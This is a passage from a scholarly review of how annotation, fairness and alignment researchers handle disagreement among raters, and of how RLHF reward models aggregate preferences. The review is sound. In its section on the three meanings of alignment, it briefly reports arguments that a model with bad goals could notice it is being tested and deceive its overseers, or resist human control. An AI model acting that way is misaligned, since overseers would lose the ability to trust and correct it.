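A table of links does not distinguish a passing mention from a borrowed method. Durmus and colleagues cite the widest range of work of the seven, covering annotation, culture, fairness and alignment, but they use these sources in very different ways.

Durmus and colleagues tested a model from the work of Bai and colleagues. They cite the human-rights paper for its definition of "the West" and to support the point that AI development centres on Western settings. They cite the annotation papers in one sentence about a limitation. They averaged the survey answers within each country, and they admit that it is unclear what to do when people within a country disagree. They cite Davani and colleagues, two papers by Gordon and colleagues, and Gabriel and Ghazavi's chapter on value alignment for this point. That sentence brings together perspectivist research and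 the philosophy of alignment, but the method stays the same. If the country were our ten raters, the model would be compared with a 70–30 split, with no record of who the three dissenters were.

Durmus and colleagues say even less about the paper by Arora and colleagues, which put questions from the World Values Survey to language models more than a year before theirs did. They list it with three other papers on ambiguity and diverse human experience, and name a different study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), as their inspiration. Because they cite Arora and colleagues, their work doesn't count as a rediscovery under this report's test, but a reader would have to follow up the citation to learn that both studies used the same survey.

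Sorensen and colleagues made much heavier use of *Jury Learning*, basing one of their three kinds of benchmark on it. This "jury-pluralistic" benchmark scores a model's reply separately for each member of a chosen population, then combines the scores by an explicit rule, such as taking the average or the score of the least satisfied person. This is the sample's clearest transfer of an idea from annotation research to alignment. The simple explanation is that Mitchell Gordon, the first author of *Jury Learning*, also co-authored the roadmap.

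### The older papers that the roadmap left out

*Jury Learning* is the only one of the five annotation and culture papers that Sorensen and colleagues cite. They also leave out Aroyo and Welty's 2015 article. They draw on more recent annotation research, all of it from 2023. They cite DICES at three separate points; it is a dataset by Aroyo and co-authors in which a diverse group of raters judged the safety of chatbot conversations. They also cite an experiment by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein on predicting the ratings of particular groups, and a study of whose views NLP datasets and models match.

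Someone who followed citations from the roadmap could still find most of the older papers. *Jury Learning* cites Davani and colleagues. Durmus and colleagues cite the human-rights paper and Arora and colleagues, who cite Hershcovich and colleagues. Plank's paper is the only one in the sample that can't be reached this way.

That is unfortunate, because Plank's paper is the closest to the roadmap's own proposals. She complained that NLP researchers who trained models on disagreement still tested them against a single "hard" label, usually the majority's. She listed ways to compare a model's probabilities with the full distribution of human answers, called a "soft" label. One of them, from a 2020 paper by Nie, Zhou and Bansal, measured the difference between the two distributions with either Kullback–Leibler or Jensen–Shannon divergence.

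Suppose a model gives "not offensive" a probability of 0.95 for the comment that seven of ten raters found acceptable. The model is right when scored against the hard label, but its Jensen–Shannon distance from the 70–30 split is about 0.29, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Sorensen and colleagues define a "distributionally pluralistic" model as one that gives each answer as often as a reference population does. They advise researchers to compare distributions instead of averages, and they use Jensen–Shannon distance themselves, a calculation that annotation researchers would recognise.

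Sorensen and colleagues' advice to compare distributions is close to a rediscovery of Plank's, but they don't present the measure as new, and they credit it to recent studies of survey questions. They also use it to examine whether alignment training moves models away from the populations they are meant to represent, which Plank did not discuss.

A smaller omission involves the difficulty of modelling people one by one. Davani and colleagues, whose datasets had 18 and 82 annotators, warned that a separate output for each person might be impractical with more than 8,000 annotators, and suggested grouping people who tend to agree. Sorensen and colleagues had the same difficulty with juries, since estimating each juror's preferences may take a lot of data, and suggested grouping people by a characteristic such as nationality. These methods can give different results. Grouping by agreement keeps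 the three raters who found the comment offensive together, even if they come from three countries and grouping by nationality would separate them.

At least one contributor to the roadmap knew of the alternative. Gordon and colleagues had recommended research on finding the different voices in a dataset without relying on demographic labels, and Gordon worked on both papers. The roadmap also doesn't cite *Annotators With Attitudes* (2022), a study of how raters' beliefs and identities affect what they call toxic, even though Yejin Choi co-wrote both. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that a paper's writers didn't know the work.

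### People who worked on more than one side

A few researchers repeatedly link the communities. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran co-wrote *Dealing with Disagreements* in annotation research, the human-rights paper in fairness, and DICES in the evaluation of chatbot safety. Mark Díaz co-wrote two of the three. Gebru and Mitchell, two of the best-known researchers in fairness, wrote the human-rights paper with Prabhakaran and Gabriel, whose 2020 article is a standard citation in alignment.

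Esin Durmus co-wrote *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* before leading the Anthropic study. Her co-author Tatsunori Hashimoto had also worked on *Jury Learning*. Durmus and colleagues thank Hashimoto and Gabriel for comments on a draft of the Anthropic study, and Sorensen and colleagues also thank Gabriel. The acknowledgements in the annotation papers name different people. Plank, for example, thanks three computational linguists and mentions discussions at an ACL workshop.

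Research groups can also be connected by reading the same work. Durmus and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, don't cite the cross-cultural NLP paper by Hershcovich and colleagues, but the two papers share at least nine references, including *Dealing with Disagreements*, *Jury Learning*, the FAccT paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and a survey of how unevenly NLP serves the world's languages. A record of direct citations would miss this connection.

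*Jury Learning* doesn't clearly belong to any of the three communities. Gordon and his colleagues describe their backgrounds as ranging from human–computer interaction (HCI) and machine learning to media psychology, and they presented the work at CHI, the main HCI conference. All but one of the later papers in the table cite it. The paper in the sample that best connected the three communities therefore came from a fourth field, which a study of NLP, fairness and safety could easily leave out.

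### Citation after the roadmap

By 2026 the communities' vocabularies had started to mix. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation with more than 300 references, has a section headed "Pluralistic aggregation and perspectivist adjudication". The review cites ten works on the move towards treating disagreement as a signal, and seventeen for the claim that majority voting discriminates against some groups. According to the review, the majority label typically defaults to a Western, White and male perspective.

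Annotation researchers could have taken the word "pluralistic" from political theory as easily as from alignment, so the heading alone doesn't prove that they were reading alignment papers. There is firmer evidence that alignment researchers were reading annotation papers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* cites Aroyo and Welty's original article, and none of the alignment papers in the table had cited annotation work that old.

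### Where each community met

Annotation researchers met to discuss disagreement long before they called themselves perspectivists. Plank cites a paper from a 2008 workshop on human judgments in computational linguistics and another from a 2018 workshop on crowdsourcing. The work was scattered, and in 2021 alone, papers she cites appeared at a workshop on linguistic annotation, a workshop on benchmarking and a NeurIPS workshop on data. The NeurIPS paper, *Whose Ground Truth?*, by Emily Denton, Díaz, Prabhakaran and others, considered how annotators' individual and collective identities affect a dataset.

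NLPerspectives, the workshop on perspectivist approaches to NLP, gave this research a regular venue. It first met in Marseille in June 2022, alongside a conference on language resources. Plank encouraged her readers to join Learning With Disagreements, a 2023 shared task in which competing teams built models from datasets that keep every annotator's label.

Cross-cultural NLP got its own workshop a year later, when C3NLP (Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP) first met in Dubrovnik in May 2023. Prabhakaran was among its organisers. Arora and colleagues published the final version of their study there. Durmus and colleagues cited that version in June, so work from a small NLP workshop could reach a safety laboratory within about a month.

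The fairness community's meetings included NLP work from early on. FAccT, which began in 2018 under the name FAT*, grew out of workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. At the 2017 workshop, Su Lin Blodgett and Brendan O'Connor presented a paper on how NLP tools handle African-American English. AIES also began in 2018, and its first programme included a paper by Lucas Dixon and colleagues on unintended bias in text classifiers. Davani and colleagues cite that paper and thank Dixon for his comments on theirs.

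Safety laboratories also published at FAccT. In 2022 Anthropic published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* there, and a DeepMind team published a taxonomy of language model risks. Durmus and colleagues cite both. These papers are evidence that FAccT wasn't closed to the laboratories, but two papers in one year don't amount to a regular exchange.

Much of the safety community's discussion happened on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, on personal blogs and in preprints. Sorensen and colleagues cite one such blog post, Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard, in the same list as conference papers.

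Pluralistic alignment got its own workshop in December 2024, at NeurIPS in Vancouver, ten months after the first version of the roadmap. In February 2025, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris. Its name includes both safety and ethics, which the bibliometric studies had counted separately.

| Date | Meeting | Community |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | First FAccT (as FAT*) and first AIES | Fairness |
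| June 2022 | First NLPerspectives workshop | Annotation research in NLP |
| May 2023 | First C3NLP workshop | Cross-cultural NLP |
| December 2024 | NeurIPS workshop on pluralistic alignment | Alignment and NLP |
| February 2025 | First IASEAI conference | Safety and ethics |

Each community thus had its own venue for discussing plural values before any meeting was devoted to pluralistic alignment. For most of the period covered by the table, a researcher who wanted to hear about annotators, cultures and reward models had to attend at least two conferences or rely on personal contacts.

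### How the safety community formed

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share moral convictions and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. The groups shared an interest in existential risk, longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future) and effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good).

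The study examines four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. A newcomer can learn about the field on a forum, get advice on how to enter it, and win a prize for work on a problem the community has defined, all without attending an ACL conference or FAccT. Members then move into companies, universities and policy organisations, and take the community's assumptions with them.

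The study plausibly explains how a field can grow quickly with little contact with neighbouring fields, but it covers only the safety community and has no comparison group. Academic NLP, which also has its own training, prizes and career ladder, may be just as self-contained. The study also doesn't specifically track research on plural values, where other evidence suggests that contact was closer.

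The nearest equivalent for the fairness community is *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), by Benjamin Laufer and colleagues. They classified the conference's papers by topic, method and discipline, analysed its citation network and sent a questionnaire to people in the community. Because they were studying their own field, they focused on its gaps and practical influence. The two studies differ in their questions and methods, so we can't use them to determine which community was more closed.

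### Why exchange was limited

Timing explains much of the lack of citations on the NLP side. Davani and colleagues published their preprint in October 2021, before InstructGPT and more than a year before ChatGPT. They were building classifiers for hate speech and emotion, and their annotators labelled comments rather than comparing chatbot replies. RLHF already existed, but none of the five annotation and culture papers cites the 2017 paper that introduced learning from human comparisons. At that point, most hate speech researchers had no particular reason to think a method for training agents was relevant to their work.

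Timing doesn't excuse the alignment researchers in the same way, because the annotation papers had already been published. A preference for recent work probably mattered more. About two-thirds of the roadmap's roughly 135 references date from 2022 or later. Many of the older ones are philosophy or social science, including Kant, Tocqueville, Berlin and Rawls, and none is a study of annotators who disagree. For data, Sorensen and colleagues went back only about two years. In such a fast-moving field, a 2015 article on medical sentences is easy to miss, particularly if its authors have published something newer on chatbots.

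Publication habits explain less of the separation than is often assumed. The laboratories rely heavily on preprints. Durmus and colleagues cite eight earlier Anthropic papers and list only one, the FAccT paper, with a conference. NLP researchers usually publish in ACL proceedings, but they also post preprints on the same server, and these spread quickly. Gordon and colleagues cited *Dealing with Disagreements* four months after it appeared, and Hershcovich and colleagues cited *Jury Learning* after about one month. Everyone had access to the same papers, but the papers differed in whether they reached people who were already looking for them.

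Funding is harder to judge. The papers in this sample don't divide by funder, although philanthropies connected with effective altruism have paid for a good deal of safety research and would naturally favour problems that matter to that community. Plank had a grant from the European Research Council. Hershcovich and colleagues had money from the European Union, a Danish innovation fund and the Swedish Research Council. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge an Apple fellowship, a museum, a foundation and a Stanford institute. Sorensen and colleagues, whose subject is alignment, had money from the Institute for Humane Studies, the Allen Institute for AI and two American military research agencies. Their funding can't be the reason they didn't cite Plank. Funding may have affected which problems whole communities took up, but the acknowledgements in a handful of papers aren't enough to tell.

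Open hostility explains few of the gaps in this table, though it is real and gets the most attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that some ethics papers reject the safety community's concerns outright. But Durmus and colleagues, at a company founded by people worried about catastrophic risk, cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors include prominent critics of the large laboratories. Gebru, one of those critics, wrote the human-rights paper with a philosopher from DeepMind.

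Most of the missing citations are between researchers who have no dispute with each other. Choi and several of her co-authors on the roadmap are NLP researchers, and they share Plank's view that human disagreement is worth keeping. One of the sharper disputes in these reference lists was within NLP. In 2021 Choi, Liwei Jiang and others presented Delphi, a model that made moral judgments about everyday situations, and Zeerak Talat and colleagues published a critical response. Hershcovich and colleagues cite both papers. Arora and colleagues cite the response on the danger that a model could impose one set of ethics on people who don't share it. The dispute brought the question of plural values to the attention of culture researchers, and Choi and Jiang later helped write the roadmap.

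## What each community means by values, culture and alignment

Vocabulary may explain some of the missing citations. Someone who searches for "heterogeneous preferences" won't find a paper that describes a seven-to-three split among ten people as "annotator disagreement". Shared words can also mislead, since two papers on "safety" may have little else in common. Several teams have reviewed large numbers of papers and found that most researchers don't define their central terms.

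### Values as preferences

Andrew Smart and colleagues, in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, looked for the theory of value behind research on value alignment. They started from four widely cited papers: the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, the InstructGPT paper, and two by Anthropic on training helpful and harmless assistants. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four, ranked them by citations and dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94 (the paper's list of contributions rounds this to 100). Two coders read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

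Of the papers reviewed, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. In 82 per cent, the researchers used preferences in place of values, usually by having a person or another model choose the better of two replies. Only 9 per cent based values on principles. In 91 per cent, the researchers didn't say which people's values the model should follow, and many also didn't say how many raters they had used.

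A rater might choose reply B for the disputed comment because she believes in free speech, or because the reply is shorter. Either way, the company could describe the trained model as aligned with human values.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues put average agreement between coders at about 85 per cent, but the 15 figures in their table average about 70 per cent. The coders agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines value, only about eight points more than the 67 per cent expected if each had answered "no" at random for 79 per cent of papers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.22 for this question. Coders agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, and on whether its account of values was "thin" (purely calculative) or "thick" (placed in a social setting). The finding about preferences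 is more reliable, with 86 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.47.

Even so, the main result probably holds. If coders disagreed on a quarter of the papers and answered "no" 79 per cent of the time overall, both must have answered "no" for roughly two-thirds of the papers. Smart and colleagues also defend their low kappa scores by arguing that kappa wrongly treats coders as interchangeable, and they cite Aroyo and Welty. This perspectivist defence works for a question like "thin or thick", where two careful readers may reasonably differ, but less well for whether a paper contains a definition.

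The sampling also favours one answer. All four starting papers belong to the RLHF tradition, and researchers who cite them are likely to train models on comparisons. The 82 per cent therefore partly reflects who cites InstructGPT. Smart and colleagues acknowledge something similar about utility maximisation. They found it in 87 per cent of the papers and call this unsurprising because reward modelling depends on it. A philosophical article on values, or a paper on AI takeover, could be included only if it cited one of the four starting papers.

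*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) instead began with a database search, which returned 535 papers in November 2023, of which 90 remained after a full reading. But the search accepted "human preference" as an alternative to "value alignment", so this review also linked the two ideas before the reading began.

Some alignment researchers say what they mean by a value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value", which would set conditions on what counts as one. Love and responsibility would qualify, but an addiction or a passing fad wouldn't. People could still hold whichever values they liked, much as grammar limits how people form sentences but not what they say. Safety researchers were discussing the problem before Smart and colleagues measured it. The safety research agenda *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large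 Language Models* (2024) asked whether "value alignment" was the right framework, since it was unsettled whether values exist and whether any are universal.

Others left values undefined on purpose. In a 2023 OpenAI paper that Smart and colleagues quote, Collin Burns and co-authors assume that "we do not need to solve hard philosophical questions of human values" before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to prevent catastrophe. That is defensible if the aim is to prevent disasters that almost everyone would reject, but it doesn't help with the disputed comment, where either decision would be acceptable to somebody.

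### Culture as country and language

Cross-cultural NLP also lacks a clear definition of its central concept. Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on culture in language models, published between 2020 and 2024, and found no explicit attempt to define culture. Some papers offered a broad phrase, such as the way of life of a group, but in practice what counted as culture depended on the dataset. Region stood in for culture in 37 papers, language in 35 and both in 17.

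Adilazuarda and colleagues call these stand-ins "proxies" and divide them into two kinds. A demographic proxy, such as a country or a religion, identifies the people. A semantic proxy, such as food or kinship, identifies the part of life under study. A test of how much a model knows about Indonesian festivals uses one of each. They consider using proxies sensible because nobody can measure culture directly, but they want researchers to state which part of culture a study has measured. They also note that the usual list of demographic proxies follows Western debates about diversity and tends to omit caste.

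Language is an especially rough proxy for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. These people use different health systems and may have different beliefs about illness. Researchers still rely on language because every prompt is written in one, whereas users rarely describe their local guidelines.

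Survey scores are another common substitute for culture. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 hand-picked benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that they treat culture in four ways. Some treat it as facts to know. Others treat it as shared attitudes, which researchers often take from surveys. A third group tests behaviour in particular situations, and a fourth tests for stereotypes. Most of the prominent benchmarks fall into the first two groups. AlKhamissi and colleagues object that people within a culture argue about it and change it, and that a national average hides this.

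Papers in both literatures seldom define the central concept they measure. The culture papers usually name a group, even if it is only "people in Indonesia", but most papers in Smart and colleagues' sample neither define values nor specify whose they mean.

Reviews from 2026 suggest that little has changed since Adilazuarda and colleagues' survey. According to *The Culture Funnel* (2026), researchers still have no unified definition of culture and define it through datasets. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, drew on more than 50 papers and again found countries, languages and value surveys used as substitutes for culture. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CULTUREMINE*, covered more than 375 papers, over half of them from 2025. They did not redefine culture but let each paper's authors decide whether their work was about it, and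 they still found that dataset builders used convenient proxies more often than frameworks from social science.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) is an exception. It recruited more than 150 people from each community it studied and screened them on several indicators, including ethnicity, length of residence, family background and the culture they said they belonged to. It also kept each person's judgments separate, so annotation researchers would recognise the result as a perspectivist dataset.

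Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, doubt that more data would help. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a twitch and a wink, which are the same eyelid movement with different meanings. They argue that a model can't be culturally aligned in general, because cultural meaning depends on the particular exchange and user. If they are right, we learn little from a single score for how well a model matches Indonesia. They recommend ethnographic evaluation instead but don't test it, and its results would be harder to compare across models.

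### Three meanings of alignment

Researchers define alignment more often than they define values or culture, but in incompatible ways. Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings, based on what researchers want to align and what they want to align it with.

"Task reliability" means an AI does what we want it to do. "Social judiciousness" concerns a system's effects in the setting where people use it, so a system is misaligned if it creates, perpetuates or worsens undesirable social trends. "Takeover avoidance" concerns the goals of future systems more capable than people. Such a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, and the main fear is that it would resist human control.

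If the developer wants the chatbot to recommend leaving the disputed comment up, and it always does, the chatbot is aligned in the first sense. It is misaligned in the second sense if millions of such replies discourage the people whom the word insults from taking part in online discussion. Neither fact shows whether a future model would try to escape its developer's control.

Even the first meaning is ambiguous. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an "intention" can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. That makes it easy to decide after the fact what somebody must have intended, so the paper recommends specifying the target before judging the system.

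Jha and colleagues argue that work towards one kind of alignment can damage another. Their main example is hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. Reducing it helps social judiciousness, because the model spreads less misinformation. But a model with a more accurate picture of the world may also understand its own situation better, including when somebody is testing it. A model with bad goals could use that knowledge to deceive its overseers, so researchers who worry about takeover might oppose reducing hallucination without other safeguards.

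Jha and colleagues argue only that this could happen, and leave the size of the effect to future experiments. The conclusion that two teams can both say "alignment" and want different things from the same model is well supported. Jha and colleagues go too far when they conclude from such conflicts that no single ideal could unify the three meanings. A single ideal can include trade-offs, just as car designers trade crash protection against weight and still have one idea of a good car.

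Jha and colleagues associate AI ethics with social judiciousness and AI safety with takeover avoidance, and call Roytburg and Miller's proposals for unifying the two fields premature. Research on plural values doesn't fit this division well. In Jha and colleagues' example, a company successfully gives a model values chosen from the top down rather than democratically. They count this as a success for task reliability and a failure for social judiciousness, and the example doesn't involve takeover. The clearest conflict between the aims of safety and ethics is therefore mostly about subjects other than plural values.

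### One question answered in three ways

Sorensen and colleagues gave pluralistic alignment more exact definitions than most research on values has. They call an answer to a question "reasonable" if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Designers may also rule some answers out, for example for safety reasons.

The Overton type is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. The table shows how all three definitions apply to the ten raters for the question "Should a moderator delete this comment?"

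| Type | Definition | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | M(x) = W(x), where W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers | Presents the case for deleting the comment and the case for leaving it up |
| Steerable | For each attribute a in a chosen set, M(x, a) is consistent with a or follows from it | Argues for deletion when asked to answer from the view of people who hear the word as a slur |
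| Distributional | M gives each answer as often as a reference population does | Answers "leave it up" in 70 per cent of runs and "delete it" in 30 per cent |

A model can satisfy one definition and fail the others. A user can't tell from an Overton model's answer which view is more common. A distributional model gets the proportions right across many answers, but a user who asks once sees only one side. RLHF can produce a distributional model by accident if the penalty for drifting from the original model has the right weight.

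Each type also has its own risks. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn Overton window gives fringe views false balance, that steering by broad attributes can stereotype people, and that a distributional model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as the population holds it.

Somebody must also choose the population. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Meng-Chen Wu and Umesh Bodhwani ask researchers to say whether they mean a population as a whole, a country or region, or a subgroup. They imagine two groups of equal size, with 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second choosing option A. A model that predicts 20 per cent for the first group and 80 per cent for the second is wrong by 60 points about each, but its overall average of 50 per cent is correct.

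A predicted distribution can also be close to the real one and still leave out an answer that some people gave. If respondents split 70–20–10 over three answers and a model predicts 70–30–0, it misplaces only a tenth of the total, but it leaves out the answer that one respondent in ten chose. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking for missing answers as well as measuring the distance between distributions.

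Researchers who write about pluralism can be as vague as those who write about values. In one review, only 29 of the 70 works stated both a type of pluralism and a group of real people to test it against.

Wu and Bodhwani also separate pluralistic alignment from three neighbouring kinds of research:

- Perspectivism concerns how researchers handle judgments, so a dataset that records all ten raters' answers is perspectivist whatever a chatbot later does with it.
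- Cultural alignment can succeed by matching a country's dominant norm, even if many people there reject it.
- Personalisation fits a model to one user. It could learn that a particular rater wants such comments deleted and still know nothing about how many people agree with her.

Perspectivism is the closest to distributional pluralism. A 70–30 "soft" label from ten annotators looks like the target for a distributionally pluralistic model. But the label describes only the ten people a company happened to hire, whereas a claim about distributional pluralism needs raters who represent a defined population. With better sampling, the label would support such a claim, so researchers on either side could use much of the other's work.

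### Where the terms match

The table below shows how each community uses each term or, if the community has no such term, gives its nearest equivalent. A dash means that the works discussed here contain no clear use.

| Term | NLP | Fairness research | Safety and alignment research | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Annotators give different labels | A model's opinions differ from the public's | Raters have different preferences | Yes, between annotators and raters |
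| Noise | Variation that others wrongly average away | – | The same, and also sampling error | Yes, in the first sense |
| Bias | A lean towards the West; stereotypes; distance from the average rater | Unrepresentative data and unequal treatment | A lean towards values that are easy to encode | In part, on stereotypes |
| Hidden context | Facts about annotators or users that nobody recorded | The social setting around a system | Unobserved facts that affect a rater's choice | Closely, for annotators and raters |
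| Safety | Refusing harmful requests; avoiding text that harms people in a given culture | – | Keeping control of highly capable systems | Mostly in name only |
| Value lock-in | A "cycle of cultural homogeneity" | Models preserving the norms of one period | Society-wide entrenchment of values or beliefs | Often, though the scale differs |
| Values | Survey answers and moral judgments | An outside standard for social effects | Preferences between replies | Less than they seem to |

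"Noise" is the term that has spread most widely without changing its meaning, from Aroyo and Welty's article to Sorensen and colleagues' complaint about RLHF. Orlowski and colleagues want developers to treat cultural nuance "not as noise in the data" but as something to aim for. Wu and Bodhwani also use the word this way, but they warn about "sampling noise" too, the random error in an estimate from a small group. Both meanings matter for the three dissenters, who may represent a real minority view or may only reflect which ten people happened to answer.

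"Bias" is used less consistently. Adilazuarda and colleagues use it for a model's lean towards Western culture, and compare the vague use of "culture" in NLP with what Blodgett and co-authors found about "bias" in 2020. AlKhamissi and colleagues' scheme counts stereotype benchmarks, such as BBQ for question answering, as measures of culture, although they are also essential to fairness research. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* uses the word in another sense, warning that the choice of values may be "heavily biased" towards those that are technically easy to encode. Gabriel made much the same point in 2020 without using the word.

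Alignment researchers use the term "hidden context" for a problem that annotation researchers also know well. Smart and colleagues quote Poddar and co-authors, who wrote in 2024 that "unobserved, hidden user context" affects people's preferences. If three raters object to the comment because others have used the word against them, and the dataset doesn't record this, their experience is hidden context. Annotator-level data can reveal part of it, especially if the dataset also records people's backgrounds. The 2023 proof about hidden context by Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore applies to a situation that annotation researchers had studied for years. Facts are also missing in the Spanish medical question, but they concern the person using the model rather than the people who trained it.

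Three papers describe a similar concern about "value lock-in" under different names, so someone who searched only for "lock-in" could miss two of them. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) uses the term for models that preserve the norms of the period their training text comes from. Its example is "queer", a slur that the people it targeted reclaimed. A model trained on older text could make such a change harder, which is also the risk with our disputed comment. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) describes "calcified values" that strengthen a dominant culture through a feedback loop, and suggests value pluralism as one remedy. Adilazuarda and colleagues write of a "cycle of cultural homogeneity".

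Alignment researchers use "lock-in" in several senses. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) traces "value lock-in" to the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who discussed advanced AI fixing the values of whole societies. The paper adapts the term to one person whose preferences an AI system keeps unnaturally fixed during an interaction. *ProgressGym* (2024) applies the society-wide meaning to current language models, so its concern is close to the one about reclaimed slurs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) narrows the term to confident false beliefs that spread through a population. Its study of real chatbot conversations found that conceptual diversity fell around the release of new model versions, which partly supports the hypothesis. A solution to locked-in beliefs may not work for locked-in values, because evidence can correct a false belief,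 but a dominant value may not be false.

"Safety" is the most misleading of these words, because an NLP researcher could work on it without asking whether people can keep control of a superhuman system. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Esra Dönmez and Agnieszka Falenska reviewed 281 alignment papers from the ACL's archive. Among papers with a clear target, the largest group dealt with safety, which often meant that a model refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it. The term also covered contested matters such as bias and ethics. Chakraborty and colleagues list "cultural safety and harm reduction" as a skill, which includes recognising text that would be harmful in a particular culture.

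Dönmez and Falenska also found that the most common label for a paper's alignment target was "underspecified". Their coders assigned labels from titles and abstracts, so some of these papers may state their target in the full text. The coders reported that papers used "values", "safety" and "fairness" in widely varying ways. This confusion exists within NLP, so better translation between communities wouldn't remove it.

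These differences affect which papers a literature search finds. Dönmez and Falenska searched ACL abstracts from 2022 to 2025 for words such as "alignment", "value" and "preferences", but not "culture". Cultural alignment was the main theme of only 16 papers in their final set. Chakraborty and colleagues collected more than 375 papers on culture by searching the same archive and adding some by hand. Part of this gap is a real difference in subject, since many of those papers concern translation or factual knowledge. But a reader who relied on the alignment review would still get a poor idea of how much cultural research might bear on alignment.

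The communities' different terms have hidden shared work mostly in research on people who judge the same thing differently. Annotators, raters and survey respondents may be answering similar questions, and the same calculations often apply to their answers. The communities differ over safety and takeover mainly because they have different aims, which a common glossary wouldn't settle. This matters for a proposal by Jha and colleagues that conferences create separate reviewer pools for different kinds of alignment. Separate pools make sense for a paper on demographic bias and a paper on deceptive AI. But for a paper on how reward models treat dissenting raters, they could exclude the reviewers most likely to know the earlier work on annotators.

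## Formal results on combining conflicting judgments

The winner can depend on the rule used to pool people's judgments. Suppose five people rank three replies from a chatbot. Three rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. If we count first choices, A wins by three to two. The Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, gives a reply two points for each first place and one for each second place. Because nobody ranks B last, it wins under this rule with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C.

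Neither result shows how the group was split. The Borda totals don't show which of the two leading replies most people prefer. If two people ranked the replies A, B, C, two ranked them B, A, C and one ranked them C, B, A, the totals would again be 6, 7 and 2, but a majority would prefer B to A, the reverse of the original group. The totals also don't measure how much each person cares.

### Why a reward model behaves like a Borda count

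Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary training on people's comparisons ranks replies by Borda count. They define hidden context as anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity, lapses of attention and, when a company merges helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, which of the two the rater was asked to judge.

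Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grants makes four in five students worse off by 1 point each, because it annoys them, and makes the fifth better off by 10 points. The average student gains 1.2 points, but 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving the grants out, so the chatbot learns not to mention them.

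*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted average chance of beating the others equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the replies end up ranked by their actual win rates, which are rescaled Borda scores. In the example, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. A reward model fitted to these answers scores B about 0.3 above A, so it predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do.

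The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs of replies, and a model that can give each reply any score. Real reward models only approximate these conditions. Developers can also change the voting rule without noticing. According to Halpern and colleagues, many take a majority vote on each pair before training, which produces the Copeland rule. Under that rule, the reply that wins the most pairwise contests comes first, which is A in the example. Two companies could therefore ask the same five people the same questions and train their chatbots to give opposite answers.

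Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Borda ranking matches the ranking by average satisfaction when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. The two rankings can differ in general, and they also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Raters may also have a reason to lie. If the three who favour A claimed to rank the replies A, C, B, the totals would be 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, and A would win.

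Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded is affecting the raters' judgments. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected this mixture without data on which criterion each rater had used. The observed text explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent for harmlessness alone, and 53 per cent for the two combined.

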